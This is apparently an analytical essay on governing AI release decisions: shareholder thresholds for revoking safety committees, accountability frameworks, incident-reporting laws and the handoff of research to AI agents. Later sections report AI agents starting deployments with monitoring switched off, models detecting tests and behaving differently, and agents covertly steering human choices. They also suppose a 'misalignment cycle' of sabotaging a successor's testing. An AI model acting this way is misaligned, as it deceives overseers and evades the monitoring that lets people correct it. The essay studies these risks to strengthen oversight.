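Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* answers criticism of unanimity by considering mistrials and communication between jurors. Of the two, communication is the easier remedy for a release committee. If members honestly describe their warning signs to each other before the vote, they don't have to guess what their colleagues saw.

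A committee under the company's control raises a different problem. *When Consensus Acquits* studies courts in which someone may have captured the judges. In that setting a unanimous verdict is suspicious, because honest and captured courts are hardest to tell apart when every judge agrees. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. A company need not reverse unanimous decisions, but if all five employees on a committee approve a risky model, it could ask an outsider to check.

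### How many shareholders it takes to revoke

Suppose the company's shareholders can abolish the release committee. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, a technology company 30% and a pension fund 19.9%.

| Votes needed to abolish the committee | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| More than half | The founders alone |
| Two-thirds | The founders with either of the others |
| 75% | The founders with the technology company |
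| 85% | Only all three together |

The pension fund's influence falls and then rises as the threshold increases. At two-thirds, its support is as useful to the founders as the technology company's. At 75%, its votes make no difference, because the founders and the fund together have only 70%. At 85%, it has a veto.

That veto depends on the fund keeping its shares. If it sold shares carrying 5% of the votes to the founders, the founders and the technology company would together hold 85.1% and no longer need the fund's agreement. The fund might also use its veto to bargain for something unrelated to safety, such as a higher price for its shares.

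No threshold in the table lets the other two shareholders abolish the committee without the founders. A supermajority requirement can stop the founders from abolishing a cautious committee, but it can't help anyone remove a reckless one that the founders like. Anthropic's old requirement of 75%, later 85%, likewise protected its trust whether the trustees were doing well or badly.

### Why someone might give up the power to revoke

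People sometimes benefit from giving up control, because others can then believe their promises. For example, a government may promise to keep prices stable but be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, since cheaper borrowing creates jobs for a while. Workers and businesses that expect this raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation with little gain in jobs. The government can make its promise more believable by giving control of interest rates to a central bank that can refuse its orders to cut them.

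Political scientists call this a credible commitment. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes it as arguably a major reason for the rise of independent central banks since the 1980s.

An AI developer can face the same temptation. It may sincerely promise to halt a dangerous model, then find that a competitor is about to overtake it. Anthropic gave competition as a reason when it withdrew its promise to pause. If the people under pressure can abolish the committee that enforces such a promise, the committee gives outsiders little extra reason to believe the promise.

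The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applies this reasoning to regulators. In a 2002 debate recorded in the European Commission's *The issues of the agencies* (2002), he observed that a new parliamentary majority can undo its predecessor's work. Governments therefore increasingly hand monetary and regulatory policy to unelected bodies. In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001), Majone argues that a trustee's duty should be central to how such bodies work.

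Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002), in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, quote Majone's distinction that "Trustees are agents, but not all agents are trustees". They measure a delegate's freedom as the powers it receives minus the controls its principal keeps. A principal who wants expert advice can keep strong controls, but one who wants to make a believable promise has to give up most of them.

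The same body can be a trustee in some matters and closer to an agent in others. When the European Court of Justice interprets the EU's founding treaty, it is a trustee, because its rulings bind the member states that created it. When it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, it is closer to an agent, because the legislature can respond by changing the regulation. Similarly, Anthropic can take away its trustees' say over risky releases more easily than their power to elect directors.

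Under the ally principle, a common rule of delegation, a principal should pick a delegate who shares its preferences. *Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) explains that solving a credibility problem means breaking this rule. A chief executive who wants others to believe his promise to halt dangerous models should appoint people more willing to halt them than he is.

This freedom usually has limits. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of EU law to test Majone's distinction between delegating for efficiency and delegating for credibility. Franchino was surprised to find that legal constraints on the European Commission were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than for efficiency. A developer could similarly protect a committee from dismissal while setting strict rules about what it may consider.

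Central bankers disagree about how much independence they need. The Reserve Bank of Australia speech *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* argues that the temptation to break promises doesn't by itself require an independent bank. It also questions the Bundesbank's record, since German recessions had reduced output at least as much as recessions in countries with less independent central banks. The speech concludes that someone other than the central bank should set its goal. Christiano's division of work between citizens and experts would apply the same principle to a release committee.

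The comparison with a central bank has a weakness, because the results of a committee's decisions about releases are harder to check. Statistics offices publish inflation figures every month, but nobody can observe an epidemic that a halted model would have caused. A committee could therefore be too cautious for years, or make reckless decisions and be lucky, before anyone had good grounds to replace it.

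### The case against locking authority in

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, opposes supermajority rules as a general remedy for the faults of majority rule. People use them to keep institutions stable, encourage compromise and protect minorities. Schwartzberg objects that they give extra weight to anyone who prefers things as they are, and so fail to treat citizens' judgements with equal respect. A minority that blocks a change may also be powerful rather than vulnerable. In the US Senate, for example, opponents of civil rights laws delayed votes with the filibuster, which only a supermajority can end.

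One of her examples is the 2004 citizens' assembly in British Columbia, in which about 160 people, chosen almost at random, spent months studying the province's electoral system and proposed a new one. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, and it won a majority in 77 of 79 districts. The proposal failed because the government had required 60% of the total vote.

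Schwartzberg makes an exception for juries, where favouring one side can be justified. The same exception may cover a vote to halt a model, since releasing a dangerous model can be far worse than halting a safe one. Her criticism applies better to votes on revocation. If removing a committee requires 85% of the shares, the owners of 15.1% could keep it in place even if it keeps approving dangerous models.

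The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, replies that nearly every club, company and charity uses supermajorities, because people who join voluntarily want stability and protection from a temporary majority that might take what belongs to them. This is a good defence of a supermajority rule among shareholders, who chose to invest and never had equal votes. It applies less to the farmer in Peru, who hasn't joined anything and can't vote to remove the committee.

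### Making revocation slow or conditional

A company can protect its safety committee without giving a small group of shareholders a permanent veto. Schwartzberg would replace supermajorities with majority votes held some time apart, to give people a chance to reconsider. For example, a company could let a simple majority of shareholders abolish the committee, but only if they vote to do so twice, six months apart. The founders in the example would then have to wait six months to remove a committee that had halted this month's model.

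Posner rightly objects that such a delay also favours the existing arrangement. But it suits a developer whose temptation is likely to be temporary. Unlike an 85% threshold, a delay lets a majority make the change if they still want it when the delay ends. A reckless committee would also keep its authority for six months, which is a drawback unless someone else could halt releases in the meantime.

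Another option is to let shareholders remove members only for a stated cause. Taking money from a competitor or refusing to read test results would qualify, but an unpopular vote would not. The protection is weak if the chief executive decides whether the cause is genuine, and a court may take months to decide. The rule also protects an honest member with poor judgement, so it works better with fixed terms, after which a company can replace her without accusing her of anything.

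An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a vote from the committee's opponents to its supporters. Suppose the committee's authority ends after five years unless 85% of votes renew it. The pension fund, which could previously save the committee by voting against revocation, could now end it by voting against renewal. If renewal needed only a simple majority, the founders would decide alone. An expiry date is therefore safer when it leaves enough time to judge the committee's record and when the renewal vote isn't left to the company alone.

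A company can also require two bodies to agree, as OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general does. Suppose each of two independent bodies would approve a mistaken revocation 20% of the time and a justified one 80% of the time. Requiring both to approve lowers the chance of a mistaken revocation to 4%, but also that of a justified one to 64%.

*The limits of delegation*, a study of central banks, finds that extra vetoes can make a government's promises more credible, but that the effect depends partly on who decides which proposals come to a vote. A body that controls what the other may consider can keep a revocation off the agenda. Requiring two bodies to agree also adds little if largely the same people sit on both, as with OpenAI's two boards.

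## Accountability, and decisions passed on to AI agents

Shareholders who vote on whether to abolish a safety committee need to know what the committee did and why. A board that wants to correct its chief executive needs the same information about the executive's decisions. According to Helen Toner, OpenAI's directors did not have it for the release of ChatGPT.

### Explaining a decision, and to whom

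Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a superior. It has three requirements:

1. Information: the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. Debate: the forum can ask questions and challenge the answers.
3. Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face a penalty or a reward.

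If a developer posts a 200-page risk report on its website, but nobody can question the people who wrote it and nothing happens when their reasoning is poor, Bovens would call this transparency but not accountability. Public consultation doesn't count as accountability either, because it comes before a decision, and accountability concerns what someone has already done.

The consequences can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman who exposes waste often can't punish anyone, but parliament can act on the findings. Just Security suggests a similar arrangement for Meta's Oversight Board, which would present its yearly report to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders before their annual meeting.

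In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell who was responsible for it. Bovens discusses this as the "problem of many hands". Those holding the organisation to account can blame the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each person for their own part. He considers the last option morally the most adequate, but it requires a record of who did what. OpenAI's accounts of its August pauses contain no such record, because they attribute every step to the company.

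People can also disagree about who the forum should be. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish a delegation model, in which the powerful answer to those who granted them power, from a participation model, in which they answer to the people their decisions affect.

The World Bank does well on the first model but badly on the second. Governments created it and fund it, and the major financial powers control its executive board. Grant and Keohane say that senior officials who severely antagonise the American government have to resign, and they give the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz as an example. But if the Bank lends money for a dam that floods a village, the villagers have no seat on the board and can't dismiss anyone. They can press their own government, or hope that campaigners in richer countries will press theirs, as environmentalists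 did over dam projects in the 1980s.

An AI developer whose board reports faithfully to its shareholders treats the farmer in Peru much as the Bank treats the villagers. The farmer's position is weaker in one respect, because states gave the Bank its international role, while Grant and Keohane point out that nobody even remotely representative of the world's population authorised multinational companies to act.

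They look to narrower pressures from courts, funders, markets and public reputation rather than a vote for everyone affected, which would run into the problems Goodin described. All of these pressures work after the fact. Impeachment, for example, punishes a president who has already done wrong, whereas a president's veto can prevent a bad law. Fear of dismissal may make an executive more careful before she publishes a model's weights, but dismissing her afterwards would not undo the release.

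### Six arrangements compared

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) used six tests, including accountability, to assess sentencing software in American courts, the regulation of medical AI by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU AI Act, the UK's AI Security Institute, voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories, and international nuclear inspections, which people often propose as a model for AI. He rated an arrangement "strong" if working institutions meet the requirement, "adequate" if only minor gaps remain, "strained" if it needs reform, and "failing" if it doesn't meet the core of the requirement.

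| Dimension | What Rost asks | Voluntary commitments | UK institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could those subject to its decisions reasonably accept its reasons? | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Accountability | Do Bovens's three requirements work in practice? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside body correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate |
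| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that can use it well? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |

The FDA did best, with only one dimension strained. It publishes summaries of its decisions, has to defend them before Congress, and can recall a device.

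Rost rates the UK institute "failing" on corrigibility because it can't compel a developer to change or withhold a model, but he rates the laboratories' commitments only "strained" because laboratories can correct their own models. This is odd, because his published criteria give a "failing" to any arrangement without an outside mechanism for correction. He concedes that a reviewer could reasonably give the laboratories that rating. The ratings date from early 2026, before the EU's powers to fine developers took effect.

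Rost did all the rating himself, using a framework he designed, and he calls for independent raters to repeat the work. Even if they agreed with him, the weakest arrangements in his sample oversee the most capable models, so he can't tell whether they do badly because people designed them poorly or because such models are hard to judge. The FDA has regulated since 1906, while the laboratories' commitments date from 2023, and Rost accepts that the age of an institution would explain the pattern about as well. Without the voluntary commitments and the nuclear comparison, the number of strained or failing ratings is 3, 1, 3 and 4, going from the least to the most capable systems, which shows no clear trend.

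His account of why overseers lack information may prove more useful than the ratings. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is hard to examine because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. A legislature could require the maker to disclose the method, and any trained statistician could then check it. A frontier model, however, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, with nearly 80% accuracy in research Rost cites, and behave differently. An evaluator with full access to the weights and training records might therefore still not know how the model will behave in use.

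### What an overseer can find out

If tests can mislead, overseers also need reports of what happens outside testing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, that might not count as a reportable incident.

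The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The same law protects employees who warn about a catastrophic danger or a breach of its rules. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be protected. Covered employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. This part of the law does not protect an employee who reports only to an outside evaluator such as METR.

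New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The EU's general whistleblower directive also covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

The public still has little evidence of how well these laws work. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state's anonymized yearly summaries begin in 2027. Much of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 came from companies' own announcements, journalists and outside researchers. Rost also notes that SB 53 covers reporting and gives nobody authority over deployment. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but a developer that reports everything on time and then recklessly releases a model has not broken the reporting rules.

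Audits can check what a company chooses to say, and Illinois has passed a law providing for them. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most extensive independent assessment so far, but reports that redactions hide most of the decisive evidence from readers. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped from the assessment partway through.

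### What companies leave to AI agents

Pistillo and colleagues, at Apollo Research, use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents working inside the companies. It covers doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

Companies have gone furthest in delegating the work itself to AI agents, but they are now delegating review too. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was adding by November 2026. From Anthropic's own reports, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity a week and that people read about 50 of them, which would be less than one in a million of all records. Reading so few isn't alarming in itself, since a bank's fraud team doesn't read every transaction either, but it becomes a problem if the software misses things. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI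 has published a thorough test of the people who are supposed to catch what it misses.

People still make the most consequential decisions. Responsible scaling officers (the executives in charge of a safety policy), chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees decide whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. The evidence in *Handoff* doesn't support the claim in its executive summary that companies are increasingly passing deployment decisions to AI agents. The paper relies on Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research work, but "leads" describes tasks that an AI agent mostly completes while people supervise it and approve the result.

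It is less clear which decisions companies will keep for humans. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" but has not said which. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that these could include approving expensive training runs, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and retiring a model.

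The pressure to shorten any list of decisions that need human approval will grow as AI agents get faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 on approvals. Dropping the approvals would save 10% of the time. If AI agents cut the other 90 days of work to nine, the project takes 19 days, and dropping the approvals would save more than half of that time. Anthropic already reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

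### When approval only ratifies

A person can approve every decision without really making any of them. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Pistillo and colleagues draw on this work to argue that people given prepared options and a recommendation tend to approve what the preparer proposes.

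If AI agents ran the tests, summarized the results they picked out as important and recommended release, the five-person release committee could still ask for the original records. But if there were 10,000 records and each took five minutes to read, the members would need more than four weeks of full-time work even if they divided them up, so a committee that had to decide by Friday would read the agents' summary instead.

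Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and human participants chose that option 86% of the time. The figure would be less striking if many participants would have preferred that option anyway. The trial also concerned judgements about research rather than releases. The result still gives a company reason to check whether its own approvers are exercising judgement.

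*Handoff* proposes that the American government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence set a standard for what companies must disclose.

| What the company would disclose | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The decisions it reserves for people | Whether there is any limit |
| How often approvers reject deliberately flawed proposals | Whether they judge for themselves |
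| Every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision | Whether the limit holds |
| How many planted faults get past both software and people | Whether review works |
| The time from an AI agent's action to the repair of any damage | Whether people can keep up |
| How independently AI agents do each type of research task, and how much computing power they may allocate | How far they choose the direction of research |

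The planted faults have a precedent in airport security, where American officials project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. People who suspect a test tend to pay closer attention, so the results would probably make the company look better than it is. Measuring time would also reveal delays that a quick first response can hide. In OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the alert within minutes, but stopping the run took two and a half hours.

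Companies could report the information to the government in confidence or publish it in the safety reports that state laws require, and outsiders would check it. Apollo is an outside evaluator and could gain from such a rule, though most of the measures would be just as useful if government staff did the checking. Disclosure would meet only the first of Bovens's requirements. For consequences, *Handoff* cites two bills introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers.

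### The comparison with government agencies

Legislatures have long delegated power to expert agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes learning from how American law controls them. An agency may know far more about its subject than Congress or the courts do, and it may drift from its purpose. An AI agent can present the same two problems.

Caputo draws five lessons:

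1. A principal can balance expertise against control, because too much interference wastes the expertise and too little lets the agency pursue aims of its own.
2. A grant should have a specific and limited purpose, and some matters, such as the most critical risk thresholds, may need to stay with people or under their close instruction.
3. Procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who can't assess the science can still ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it invented later.
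4. People whom a decision affects should have a chance to comment, and the decision-maker should have to address what they say.
5. Relying on someone more competent is sometimes the right choice.

For example, an AI agent could work out how capable a model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. It would follow clear instructions and record its reasons, and an accountable person would accept or reject the result. Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and concedes that administrative law fits many of AI's problems poorly.

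The comparison between agencies and AI agents is weakest where control of an agency depends on its staff being human. Congress can summon an agency's head and demand an explanation. Anyone can question an AI agent as often as they like, and Caputo hopes that tools for studying a model's internal workings will reveal its reasons better than we can know an official's. At present, though, an agent's explanation may not match what produced its decision. Officials also lie, but an official who lies to Congress can go to prison, and other experts can contradict her. Rost doubts that a system far more capable than its overseers would have peers who could contradict it.

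An AI agent has no career to lose, so the consequences in Bovens's third requirement have to fall on a person, presumably the executive who gave the agent its authority. About 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, which makes the problem of many hands much worse. Companies would need to record who authorised each agent, and to do what.

Courts can also overrule an agency, and a rule they strike down has no legal force. A company can likewise cancel an AI agent's decision if somebody notices it, but an agent with access to the company's computers doesn't need legal force to act. OpenAI has disclosed that some of its AI agents started new deployments with monitoring switched off.

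A company can switch to another AI model in minutes, much faster than an agency can be restaffed, but AI agents may have helped to train and test the replacement. A new agency head brings her own training and opinions. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a model with hidden aims sabotages the training and testing of its successor so that the new model has the same aims and more ability. They describe this as a danger, not something that has happened. A company could reduce the risk by keeping an older model, or people, to test the new one.

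Voters elect the Congress that creates an agency, but they don't elect AI developers. A developer can't give an AI agent a right over a farmer in Peru that the developer doesn't have itself.

### Authority that is revocable only on paper

A company can write a policy that lets people overrule its AI agents, but the policy can't guarantee that they will be able to in practice. Among other things, someone has to notice a decision while there is still time to change it. If an incident set off 5,000 alerts and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them. Reviewers would speed up in an emergency, but the agents could keep working in the meantime.

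Somebody must also be able to take over the AI agents' work. A release committee can reject the agents' test report if it distrusts it, but it then needs another report. If the company no longer employs people who can test a frontier model, the committee has to choose between the report it distrusts and a long delay. It still has the right to refuse, but the delay may be long enough that members stop considering it. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, when they could dismiss the chief executive but could not run the company without its staff.

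Staff can reverse a mistaken halt but not a mistaken approval to publish weights, so it makes sense to let an AI agent halt work long before letting one approve a release. OpenAI's monitoring model can already halt work. An agent with this power still needs some supervision, because a faulty monitor could keep stopping the safety research that might expose its faults.

A company could test how much control it still has by having people evaluate a model without help from AI agents, perhaps twice a year, and comparing their findings with the AI agents' report. The committee would then know, before it faced a dangerous model, how long it would take to replace a report it distrusted. Rejecting a report would be practical if the human evaluation took a week, but very difficult if it took four months.
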